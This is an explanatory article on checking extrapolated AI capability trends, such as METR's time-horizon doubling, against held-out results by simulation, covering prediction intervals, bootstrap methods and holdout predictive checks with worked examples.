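# Checking extrapolated AI evaluation trends against held-out results by simulation

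## AI evaluation trends and why their forecasts need checking

An AI evaluation trend is a series of test results for successive AI systems (models with their tools and settings), plotted against release date or training computation. Forecasters fit a statistical model, meaning a set of equations, to the results and extend the resulting curve past the last measured point to estimate when systems will reach a level of performance that none has reached yet. Researchers can test such a forecast before that date by hiding the latest results, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the hidden results.

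### What forecasters extrapolate

The simplest quantity is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a system's score is the share it gets right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against time or training compute (the amount of computation used for training). They stay near zero while every task is too hard, climb steeply, and flatten near 100%. Most benchmarks reach this plateau, called saturation, within years or even months of their introduction, so a single benchmark yields only a short trend. In an example from the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a forecaster in 2013 might have guessed the speech recognition scores of 2015 from the existing curve, but that curve gave no indication of the rise in reading comprehension scores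 after 2016.

Tracking longer trends requires a scale that outlasts any one benchmark. The best known is the time horizon, which METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced in 2025. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which evaluators estimate that the system succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the system's own working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's. Success rates can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

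### From task results to a doubling time

The calculation comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take people from a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. Each system then made about eight attempts, or runs, at each task.

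In the first stage, Kwa and colleagues fit a separate logistic curve for each system:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. If *β* is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, a system with a one-hour horizon has an 88% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 12% chance on a four-hour task. Success also falls with length on work outside METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents in October 2026 at 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

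The second stage keeps only two numbers per system, its horizon and its release date, and puts a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{release date}$$

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and the horizon's doubling time is 1/*b*. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for systems released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust the slope more than any single system's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together and leaves the slope about the same.

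Small differences in a trend's slope produce large differences in forecast dates. Getting from a one-hour horizon to one working month, or 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Both estimates come from the same chart and differ only in where the fit begins. The 7.4 doublings would take about four years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one.

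### Ability and difficulty

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with exams, since two students who sat different papers cannot simply compare marks. Their solution, item response theory, gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and infers both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. For AI systems the simplest version is

$$P(\text{system } j \text{ solves task } i) = \sigma(A_j - D_i)$$

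where *A* is the system's ability and *D* is the task's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. The time-horizon curve is a close relative that reads difficulty off the human completion time instead of inferring it from the systems' results.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured the effect of that shortcut in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve in human time and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the horizon by ten. Equal steps on the time-horizon chart need not be equal steps in ability, so a trend that looks straight on one scale can bend on the other.

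Ho and colleagues apply the same theory to whole benchmarks. Their statistical model gives each system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and it can place two systems on one scale even if they never took the same test. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method, with a rescaled version of the scale, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. The 2025 fit drew on 1,324 scores from 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. The fit used no dates, yet the abilities of the leading systems rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues extended that line to October 2028 and translated the resulting ability of about 4.4 units into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive because it does not model the causes of progress.

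### Fit and prediction

A curve can be accurate in three ways, each of which needs its own evidence. It can closely fit the results a forecaster used to draw it, predict further results of the same kind, such as the same systems' performance on new tasks, or predict how systems released later will perform.

Most of the published support for the time-horizon trend is about how well it fits past results. METR compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola on systems released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is good evidence that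 noise in the human times did not create the slope, but it doesn't show whether the slope will last.

Nguyen and Fithian went further and tested predictions on unseen tasks. They divided METR's 79 task families (groups of similar tasks) into five parts, fitted their statistical models to four, and scored the predictions on the part left out. Their flexible curves predicted the results better than the straight-line version. But the same 26 systems appeared in both the fitted and held-out data, and the fit did not use release dates. The result shows how well the curves describe existing systems on similar tasks, but does not show how well they predict the performance of new systems.

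A good fit to past results cannot settle whether a trend will hold for later systems. Suppose a chart plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, and a dozen points up to today lie almost in a straight line. One forecast continues that line, and another follows it until today and then bends away. Every measure of fit scores the two equally because they differ only after today, where there are no points.

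Real curves behave in nearly the same way. Suppose a horizon starts at one minute and doubles every six months, and evaluators follow it for three years, until it reaches 64 minutes. A second curve starts at almost the same point but levels off at 10,000 minutes, about one working month. After three years it is less than 1% below the first. No evaluation could detect that gap, since METR's January 2026 interval for GPT-5 alone ran from 117 to 480 minutes. After another five years, the first curve is at about six and a half working months, while the second is still below one. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting an S-shaped curve, because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. This is a sound reason for choosing the simpler curve, but it does not rule out a ceiling.

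A trend can also bend upwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation of AI research at Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's systems had improved since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who extended the earlier line from October 2025 would have predicted too little progress, even if the line had closely matched the results up to then.

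### A simulated check in four steps

The remedy is to recreate the forecaster's position at some past date and see how the forecast turned out.

1. Split the record. Choose a cutoff date and set aside the results of every system released after it. These are the held-out data, and nothing in them may influence the fit.
2. Fit the statistical model to the results that remain, exactly as a forecaster at the cutoff would have done.
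3. Simulate the missing results many times over. Each round draws a trend that the earlier data allow, places the later systems on it with the usual scatter around the line, and generates successes and failures on the tasks.
4. Compare the real results with the simulated ones. If the real horizons sit well inside the simulated range, the forecast has survived the test. If nearly all of them lie above it, the statistical model predicted progress that was too slow.

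Simulation shows how large a gap to expect between forecast and measurement if the trend holds. Suppose the extended trend line predicts a horizon of four hours for a system, and evaluators then measure six. Interpreting the two-hour gap requires knowing how far systems normally stray from the line and how precisely evaluators can measure them. METR's January 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Simulated results include both kinds of noise, which helps evaluators distinguish an ordinary miss from a failure of the trend. The comparison is harder for long horizons, because METR's suite had so few long tasks that by May 2026 METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

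### Who depends on the dates

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to the month-long horizon, with a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval about two years wide. Using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 would have put much of the probability in 2027. They say the interval omits most of their uncertainty, which comes from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work. Treating the two-year interval as the full range of plausible dates would therefore be overconfident, and only a comparison with later systems can show by how much.

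Many people act on such dates. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs of a slowdown, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve keeps rising. After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters moved their dates for the automation of AI research earlier. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a slight change in the acceleration of an exponential can shift the outcome dramatically.

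Government planners use the dates differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise them to prepare for a range of futures and decide in advance which events should make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They also find that the field has almost no resolved forecasts with which to judge its accuracy, and they call for systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes. Checking extrapolated trends against held-out results provides some of these comparisons without waiting until 2029.

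Checking a trend against held-out results tests how well it forecasts evaluation results. It doesn't show whether those results carry over to ordinary work, which needs separate evidence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extensions of METR's trend greatly overstate the length of the research tasks that systems complete inside OpenAI. He could be right even if every later system landed on METR's line. If later systems fall outside the simulated range, a planner has to change the forecast date for the benchmark result. If they fall inside it and Naam is right, the planner can keep that date but should expect the same performance in real research to come later.

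## How to simulate the results a fitted trend predicts

To check a trend, a forecaster simulates the results that it predicts for later systems. The spread of those results is the predictive distribution.

### From an integral to an algorithm

Let $y$ stand for the results in the fit, $\tilde y$ for later results, and $\theta$ for the parameters, such as the slope of the trend and the scatter of systems around it. ArviZ's *Prior and Posterior predictive checks*, a guide to checking Bayesian statistical models, gives the predictive distribution as

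$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\theta \mid y)\; p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\; d\theta$$

The factor $p(\theta \mid y)$ is the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameters is given the fitted results. The factor $p(\tilde y \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the later results if those parameters were true. The integral averages this probability over all possible parameters, giving more weight to the plausible ones.

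Forecasters rarely solve this integral by hand. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes the usual substitute, which is to draw one set of parameters from the posterior, simulate one data set with those parameters, and repeat. The simulated data sets are called replicated data.

With an evaluation trend, each round has five steps.

1. Draw the trend: an intercept $a$, a slope $b$ and a scatter $s$ from the posterior.
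2. Draw the new system. Its horizon is $\log_2 h = a + bx + e$, where $x$ is its release date and $e$ is its departure from the trend, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$.
3. Draw the difficulty of the tasks, since some are harder or easier than their length suggests.
4. Draw the runs. Compute the system's chance of success on each task and generate as many successes and failures as the real evaluation had runs.
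5. Estimate the horizon from the simulated runs with the procedure that evaluators apply to real ones.

Steps 3 and 4 need an equation for the chance of success. A simple extension of METR's logistic curve is

$$P(\text{success on task } i) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t_i) - u_{f(i)} - v_i\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the task's length, $u_{f(i)}$ is the extra difficulty shared by its whole task family, and $v_i$ is the extra difficulty of that task alone. If both are zero, the equation reduces to METR's curve.

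The trend does not predict release dates, task lengths or numbers of runs. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) say in *Bayesian workflow* that a simulation must either use the observed values of such inputs or include an extra model to generate them. A check on held-out systems normally uses the observed values, so it tests how capable the systems released on certain dates turned out to be, not whether forecasters could have predicted the dates.

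### Eight systems and a forecast for month 30

An invented example shows how much the first two steps contribute. Evaluators measure eight systems, released every three months from month 0 to month 21. The fitted line for the horizon in minutes is

$$\log_2 h = 5 + \frac{x}{6}$$

so the trend starts at 32 minutes and doubles every six months. The residual standard deviation is 0.5 doublings, which means that systems typically stray from the line by a factor of about 1.4. Eight points minus the two estimated quantities, intercept and slope, leave 6 degrees of freedom. At month 30, nine months after the last system, the central forecast is $2^{10}$ or 1,024 minutes, about 17 hours.

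For a straight line with normal scatter, a formula gives the same answer as the simulation. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a lesson in a regression course, sets out the interval for a new observation at $x_0$:

$$\hat y_0 \pm t^{*} s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

The 1 under the root accounts for the new system's departure from the trend. Without it, the formula gives the confidence band, which is the range for the line alone. The other two terms account for errors in the line's height and slope, and the slope term grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data.

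Here the average release month is 10.5, the sum of squares is 378, and the multiplier $t^*$ for a 95% interval is 2.447. The slope term is $19.5^2/378$, or 1.006. The confidence band comes to

$$10 \pm 2.447 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{0.125 + 1.006} = 10 \pm 1.30$$

and the prediction interval to

$$10 \pm 2.447 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{1 + 0.125 + 1.006} = 10 \pm 1.79$$

The band runs from about 6.9 to 42 hours and the prediction interval from about 4.9 to 59 hours. The table also includes two ranges that a forecaster might compute by leaving something out.

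| What varies in the simulation | 95% range at month 30 |
|---|---|
| The new system's departure only | 8.7 to 34 hours |
| The line only | 6.9 to 42 hours |
| Both, with the scatter fixed at 0.5 | 6.3 to 46 hours |
| Both, with the scatter uncertain | 4.9 to 59 hours |

A forecaster who mistakes the confidence band for a prediction interval will reject sound trends too often. Suppose the month-30 system is measured at 50 hours. That is outside the confidence band for the trend line but inside the prediction interval for a single system. Even if the trend holds exactly, about one new system in eight will fall outside the 95% confidence band at month 30. At month 24 nearly one in five would, because the band is narrower closer to the data but systems scatter just as much.

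Leaving out the uncertainty in the line also makes the interval too narrow. The interval of 8.7 to 34 hours is calculated as if the fitted slope were exact, although these eight points are compatible with doubling times from about 4.4 to 9.6 months. An interval calculated this way would contain the new system's result about 77% of the time instead of 95%. With a very large number of systems, the line would be almost certain and the correct interval would shrink towards 8.7 to 34 hours, but no further, because individual systems would still scatter around the line.

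The scatter is uncertain too. Eight points with a residual standard deviation of 0.5 are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.1. The multiplier 2.447 accounts for this uncertainty. It would be 1.96 if the scatter were known exactly. The simulation accounts for the same uncertainty by drawing a new $s$ in each round.

The prediction interval also depends heavily on the assumption that the scatter is normal. The University of Texas' *USING STATISTICS*, a set of notes on common statistical mistakes, warns that prediction intervals are less robust to departures from normality than confidence intervals for the mean. The fitted line averages over all eight systems, so one outlier has a limited effect on it, but the forecast for a new system depends on the shape of the distribution. Eight residuals are too few to show whether one system in twenty lands far above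 the trend. A forecaster who suspects that some do can replace the normal distribution in step 2 with a heavier-tailed one and see how much the range widens.

### Adding the tasks and the runs

Steps 1 and 2 produce a true horizon, but evaluators have to estimate it from successes and failures on a finite list of tasks, and the size of the error depends on the list. With METR's original suite, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, the upper bound was 2.3 times the estimate. A simulation must therefore use the tasks that the held-out systems actually attempted. Simulated results from a larger suite would vary too little, so an ordinary measurement error could look like a break in the trend.

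Drawing each task's difficulty at random lowers the expected success rate on tasks well within a system's reach and raises it on tasks well beyond it. Suppose a system has an 88% chance of success (2 on the logistic scale) on a task of typical difficulty for its length. If difficulties among tasks of that length vary with a standard deviation of 2 on the same scale, its average success rate is only about 78%, because harder tasks lower its chance of success more than easier ones raise it. A simulation that gives all tasks of one length the same difficulty, but keeps the steep curve of a single task, would predict too many successes on tasks well within the system's reach and too few on tasks well beyond it.

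Drawing task difficulties also widens the spread of simulated horizons, especially when tasks come in families. A system may solve all ten variations of one programming problem or fail them all, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. Nguyen and Fithian add a family effect and a task effect to their curve for difficulty, and the spread of both effects can change with task length. They calculate a horizon by averaging the chance of success over new tasks from new families and finding the task length at which that average is one half.

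A simulated check needs new difficulties only for tasks that no system in the fit attempted. Earlier results give information about how hard the other tasks are, so the simulation should draw each of their difficulties from the posterior for that task. Drawing new difficulties for these tasks would discard that information and break the link between old and new horizons, since an unusually hard suite lowers both. The resulting errors in the old and new horizons may cancel only in part, because later systems' horizons depend more on the long tasks that earlier systems nearly always failed.

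Real runs of one system on one task agree more often than independent draws with the same success probability would, so a simulation has to allow for correlation between them. Nguyen and Fithian use a beta-binomial distribution, which first draws a success probability for each pair of system and task, then generates all the pair's runs from that probability. The correlation $\rho$ determines how widely the drawn probability varies around the value in the equation. For example, if eight runs have an average success probability of one half and are independent, all eight agree less than 1% of the time. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they agree about 39% of the time, and together they give only as much information about the average success rate as 1.8 independent runs. Leaving out the correlation would make the simulated horizons look more precise than real measurements.

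The way evaluators launch runs can also make their results correlated. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, considers correlation most plausible among runs in one batch, because they share infrastructure and the system may produce nearly the same output each time. If an outage spoils a batch of eight runs, the eight failures provide little more evidence than one. Using runs from different batches can avoid this problem if the batches are independent.

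Zhao also distinguishes the correlation between runs at a given task length from the correlation that remains once the difficulty of the task is fixed. Suppose half the one-hour tasks have a 90% chance of success, the other half have a 10% chance, and runs of any given task are independent. Two runs of the same task then have a correlation of 0.64 if the analyst knows only that it takes an hour, and zero if the analyst also knows which kind of task it is. Step 3 has already drawn the difficulty, so step 4 should add only the correlation that remains. Adding the full correlation would count the effect of difficulty twice.

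The same danger applies to the scatter $s$. In the eight-system example, the residual of 0.5 comes from measured horizons, so it already includes the measurement errors that differ from system to system. The formula needs no additional noise if evaluators measure the new system about as precisely as the old ones. If the forecaster also simulates tasks and runs, step 2 must use a smaller scatter to avoid counting those errors twice. For example, with independent measurement errors of 0.3 doublings, the true scatter would be $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2}$, or 0.4. Fitting the trend and the individual runs jointly separates the true scatter from the measurement errors automatically.

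Step 5 matters because the estimation procedure can change the estimated horizon. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in regularization, which restrains extreme estimates, lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and changed those of earlier systems less. A 20% drop is about 0.32 doublings, almost two thirds of the residual standard deviation in the example. An analyst who compared simulated horizons from the corrected procedure with published horizons from the old one would see a gap unrelated to AI progress. If the real procedure weights task families, excludes failed runs or reports a long horizon only as a lower bound, the simulation has to do the same.

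### Several later systems share one trend

When a check involves more than one held-out system, as it usually does, the forecaster must sample one trend in each round and use it to simulate the results of all the held-out systems. If the true slope is lower than the fitted one, the forecasts for months 24 and 30 will both tend to be too high.

For the example, the formula for the correlation between the two forecast errors is

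$$\frac{\dfrac{1}{8} + \dfrac{13.5 \times 19.5}{378}}{\sqrt{1.607 \times 2.131}} \approx 0.44$$

The numbers 13.5 and 19.5 are the distances of months 24 and 30 from the average release month. The numerator is the shared error in the line, and the values under the root are the total error variances at the two dates, all in units of $s^2$. The errors in the line alone have a correlation of 0.99, but the forecast errors are less correlated because each system also departs from the trend by its own amount.

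With independent errors, both systems would land above the central forecast 25% of the time and on the same side of it 50% of the time. A correlation of 0.44 raises these chances to about 32% and 65%. Two misses in the same direction are therefore weaker evidence against the trend than they would be if the errors were independent.

The difference between drawing one trend per round and drawing a new trend for every system grows with the number of systems. For example, an analyst might have results for four systems, at months 24, 27, 30 and 33, each with a horizon twice its forecast. With a new trend for every system, the errors partly cancel, and the average miss stays within a factor of about 1.8 in 95% of rounds. The analyst would conclude that the trend had failed. With one trend per round, the limit is about 2.6, so the same results are compatible with the forecast.

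Later systems also share tasks, so the simulation should draw each task's difficulty once per round and use it for every system. Otherwise, an unusually easy set of long tasks could raise all the real horizons together, while each simulated horizon would rise only by independent chance.

### The parametric bootstrap

Forecasters who do not want to specify a prior distribution, which states how plausible the parameters are before seeing the data, can use a parametric bootstrap. They fit the trend, use the fitted equation with random errors to simulate results for the eight original release dates, and fit a new line to those results. The new line differs from the original by about as much as chance errors would cause. They then simulate the later systems' results by adding new random errors to the new line, and repeat the procedure.

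The simulation needs to refit the line in each round, because otherwise the interval is too narrow. Bürkner and colleagues also describe a simpler non-Bayesian simulation, which inserts the estimated parameters into the equation and generates new data directly. With the line and scatter fixed at their estimates, this gives the interval of 8.7 to 34 hours. Refitting the line in each round widens it to roughly 6.3 to 46 hours, which is still too narrow because every round generates data with a scatter of 0.5, as though that estimate were the true value. To correct this, the forecaster divides the forecast error in each round by the residual standard deviation of that round's artificial record. Multiplying the 2.5% and 97.5% points of these ratios by the original 0.5 recovers the interval of 4.9 to 59 hours.

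A more complete version simulates the individual runs of the original eight systems, estimates their horizons again and fits the trend to those estimates, so errors in the horizons carry over into the slope. Bürkner and colleagues warn that repeated estimation can make simulation impractical when a single fit is already slow. Logistic curves for a few dozen systems are quick to fit, but a statistical model with a separate difficulty for every task takes longer.

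The shaded 95% region on METR's published chart comes from a different bootstrap. Kwa and colleagues resampled real task families, then tasks within them, then runs, 10,000 times. This method doesn't need an equation for generating runs, but it can only reuse existing tasks and results. It also keeps the same set of systems throughout, so the region shows how far measurement noise could move the trend line. A new system can land outside the region without contradicting the trend.

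In a separate analysis, Kwa and colleagues varied one source of error at a time and measured how much each changed the forecast date for a one-month horizon. They resampled the tasks, runs and systems, changed the weighting and regularization, and multiplied the human completion times by random errors. A forecaster can do the same with the five steps above to learn whether adding systems, tasks or runs would narrow the prediction most.

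### Simulation before the fit

A Bayesian forecaster can run the simulation before fitting by drawing the parameters from the prior, which is called a prior predictive check. ArviZ recommends comparing the simulated results with general knowledge of the subject, changing the prior or the equations if the results are absurd, and only then fitting the data. In its example, a seemingly harmless prior for human height makes most simulated people shorter than a newborn or taller than an average Dutch man, and gives some a negative height.

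A seemingly vague prior on a trend's slope can imply implausible results because small monthly changes accumulate. Suppose a forecaster gives the slope a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 doubling per month, thinking this is suitably vague. Over 30 months, a slope of one standard deviation multiplies the horizon by about a billion, turning one hour into more than 120,000 years. Half the simulated trends go down. A prior concentrated on doubling times of 3 to 24 months implies 1.25 to 10 doublings over the same period, which still allows for very different rates of progress.

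Priors that look reasonable individually can also imply extreme results when combined. Gelman and colleagues simulated 100 yes-or-no outcomes from a logistic equation, with the same modest prior on the effect of every predictor. With two predictors, the share of positive outcomes varied widely between simulations, but with 15 it was usually close to 0 or 1. A forecaster who adds many task features to the equation could likewise end up assuming that a system solves nearly all the tasks in an evaluation or almost none.

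Forecasters can't run this check with some common priors. The simplest Bayesian way to get the interval of 4.9 to 59 hours uses a flat prior, under which all slopes are equally plausible, however large. Gelman and colleagues point out that nobody can draw samples from such a prior, because its total probability is infinite. The forecaster has to replace it with one that has limits. With eight systems, a prior concentrated on doubling times of 3 to 24 months would change the forecast little, since the data already narrow the range to between 4.4 and 9.6 months. It could have a large effect with only three or four systems.

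When a researcher checks an old forecast, the prior must reflect only general knowledge that was available when the forecast was made. A researcher in late 2026 who tests a forecast from early 2025 knows how quickly horizons grew in between. If that knowledge guides the choice of prior, the held-out results influence the fit even though they were never in the data.

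## How simulated results are compared with held-out ones

A simulation produces thousands of replicated data sets to compare with one set of real results. The comparison uses a test statistic, a number computed the same way from every data set, such as the average horizon. If the real value is more extreme than nearly all the simulated values, the statistical model has predicted that feature of the data badly.

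### Testing a fit on its own data

The ordinary posterior predictive check does not hold anything back. The analyst fits the statistical model to the results $y$, simulates replicated results $y^{\text{rep}}$, and finds the share of them whose test statistic $T$ is at least as large as the real one:

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

A value near 0 or 1 indicates a poor fit. The check is too lenient because it uses the same results to determine the predictive distribution and to test it, which statisticians call double use of the data.

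The example of eight systems and a fitted line shows how lenient this check can be. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its points, so with a flat prior the replicated averages centre on the real average, and the p-value for the average horizon is exactly one half. The same is true of the slope. Both p-values would still be one half if an analyst replaced the eight horizons with random numbers.

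Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024) analyse a similar case in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*. They fit a normal distribution with unknown mean to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that sample averages do not converge. When the test statistic is the mean, the p-value approaches one half as the amount of data grows, as it does for data that really are normal.

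One proposed remedy, from *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, 2005), is to recalibrate the p-value by simulating many data sets from the statistical model, computing a p-value for each, and finding where the real p-value falls among them. When the statistical model is correct, the recalibrated p-value is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. But Moran and colleagues show that this is also true in the Cauchy example, so the check still cannot distinguish the two cases.

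The ordinary check can still find faults if the test statistic measures something the model was not fitted to match. When the model is a straight line, the curvature of the residuals is a better choice than the slope. Analysts also use the check informally by plotting real and replicated data together, and *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) describes the check as mostly qualitative.

### Holdout and split predictive checks

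A holdout predictive check separates the two uses. The analyst fits the statistical model to $y$ and tests it on held-out results $y^{\text{new}}$:

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y, y^{\text{new}}\big)$$

The replicated data still come from the fit to $y$, and there are as many of them as there are held-out results. Moran and colleagues prove that this p-value is calibrated, meaning that it is uniformly distributed when the statistical model is correct, so an analyst who rejects below 0.05 will reject a correct statistical model 5% of the time. The proof requires a large sample of independent results, a test statistic that is approximately normal in such samples, and a posterior that concentrates around the true parameters.

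In two of their experiments, the holdout check detected problems that the ordinary check often missed. In the first, they fitted topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. With 1,000 topics the model was memorising the text, yet the ordinary p-value stayed near one half. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics. In the second, they fitted a linear equation to data from a nonlinear process. The holdout check rejected it 63.2% of the time, against 12.6% for the ordinary check.

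The holdout check did not reject topic models with too few topics. Moran and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that an overly simple statistical model can compensate by spreading its predictions more widely. Similarly, a straight line fitted to results that follow a curve leaves large residuals, which widen the prediction interval, so the next few systems' results may fall inside it even though the line has the wrong shape.

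Li and Huggins (2022) independently developed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* and called it the single split predictive check. Their p-value uses the opposite tail, the share of replicated values below the real one, so a p-value of 0.04 in one paper would be 0.96 in the other. They use the two-sided version, $2\min(p, 1-p)$, to treat high and low results alike.

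Li and Huggins also found that more data may not improve the chance of detecting a faulty statistical model if the model predicts the average of the test statistic correctly but gets its variability wrong. In a simulation, they fitted a Poisson distribution to counts that were far more variable than it allows. With the mean as the test statistic, the single split check detected the fault about 90% of the time, and larger samples did not raise that rate. When predictions are much too wide, the check almost never rejects the model, because the real value usually falls near the middle of the predicted range.

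In Li and Huggins's divided split predictive check, the analyst divides the data into $k$ parts, runs a single split check within each, and tests whether the $k$ p-values look uniform. A cluster of p-values around one half counts as evidence against the statistical model. The number of parts has to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of observations, $N$, and Li and Huggins suggest $k = N^{0.49}$ for well-behaved problems.

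The divided check needs more data than most evaluation trends provide. On 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, the single check rejected a normal distribution because of its standard deviation, while the divided check did not reject it on any of the five test statistics tried. Eight AI systems would make two parts of four, and holding out half of each part would leave only two systems to fit a line and estimate the scatter around it, which is impossible without a strong prior. Li and Huggins advise against the divided check when the prior supplies 1% or more of the information, and their limit for the single check is 10%.

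Every form of splitting leaves less data for fitting the trend. Suppose the forecaster with eight systems holds back the last three and fits the line to the five from months 0 to 12. If the scatter is again 0.5 doublings, the 95% interval for the horizon at month 21 extends a factor of 8.3 above and below the central forecast. With all eight systems in the fit, the factor is 3.5 at month 30, which is also nine months past the last fitted system. The check therefore tests a much less precise forecast than the one the forecaster will publish.

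### When the held-out systems are newer

Both calibration proofs assume that held-out and fitted results come from the same population, as they would if the analyst chose the held-out results at random. Splitting by release date violates this assumption by design, because the later systems are expected to be better.

For a straight line with normal scatter, the prediction interval in the example has exactly the stated coverage at month 30, even with only eight systems, provided that the line and the scatter stay the same. More complicated statistical models have no such exact result, and the proofs for random splits do not cover checks on later systems. Analysts therefore have to use simulation to estimate how often such a check would reject a trend that continues.

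Li and Huggins compared the two ways of splitting on data recorded over time. They fitted a regression to the delays of flights leaving New York in 2013 and used a test statistic based on the average delay. The two-sided p-value was 0.63 when the held-out flights came from throughout the year, but below 0.001 when they fitted the model to the first half of the data and tested it on the second. Similarly, an elaborate model of daily births in the United States, with seasonal and weekday effects, reproduced many of the correlations between days when the held-out data were interspersed with the fitted data, but none of them when the held-out data came later.

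A forecaster can use this contrast to interpret a failed check. If the trend fails both on the latest systems and on systems held out from the middle of the record, the equation was probably wrong from the start. If it fails only on the latest systems, either progress has changed or the equation has a fault that matters only beyond the data. Success on the middle systems alone only weakly supports a forecast, as the flight data show.

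### Test statistics for a trend

The test statistic determines which faults a check can find. The table gives four statistics for checking the line fitted to the original eight systems against four later ones, released at months 24, 27, 30 and 33. The mean error and the spread are in doublings, so an error of 1 means the real horizon is twice the forecast.

| Test statistic | 95% of simulated values if the trend holds | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
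|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | −1.4 to 1.4 doublings | Later horizons too high or too low overall | Errors that cancel |
| Slope among later systems | −0.03 to 0.36 doublings a month | A change of pace | A step that raises all later systems equally |
| Largest jump between neighbouring systems | Up to about 5.5-fold | A sudden advance | A gradual change |
| Spread of later systems around their own line | 0.08 to 1.35 doublings | Systems that vary more or less than before | Any error they all share |

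The ranges are wide because there are only four later systems. This is clearest for the slope, whose range runs from slowly shrinking horizons to horizons that double every 2.8 months.

Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to three just after month 21, and all four later systems lie exactly on the faster trend. Their mean error is 1.25 doublings and their slope is 0.33 doublings a month, both inside the ranges in the table. A more specific statistic, an estimate of how much the slope changed at month 21, does detect the change. It is a sum of the four errors, weighted to account for their correlation. If the original trend holds, 95% of simulated estimates lie between −0.15 and 0.15 doublings a month, but here the estimate is 0.17.

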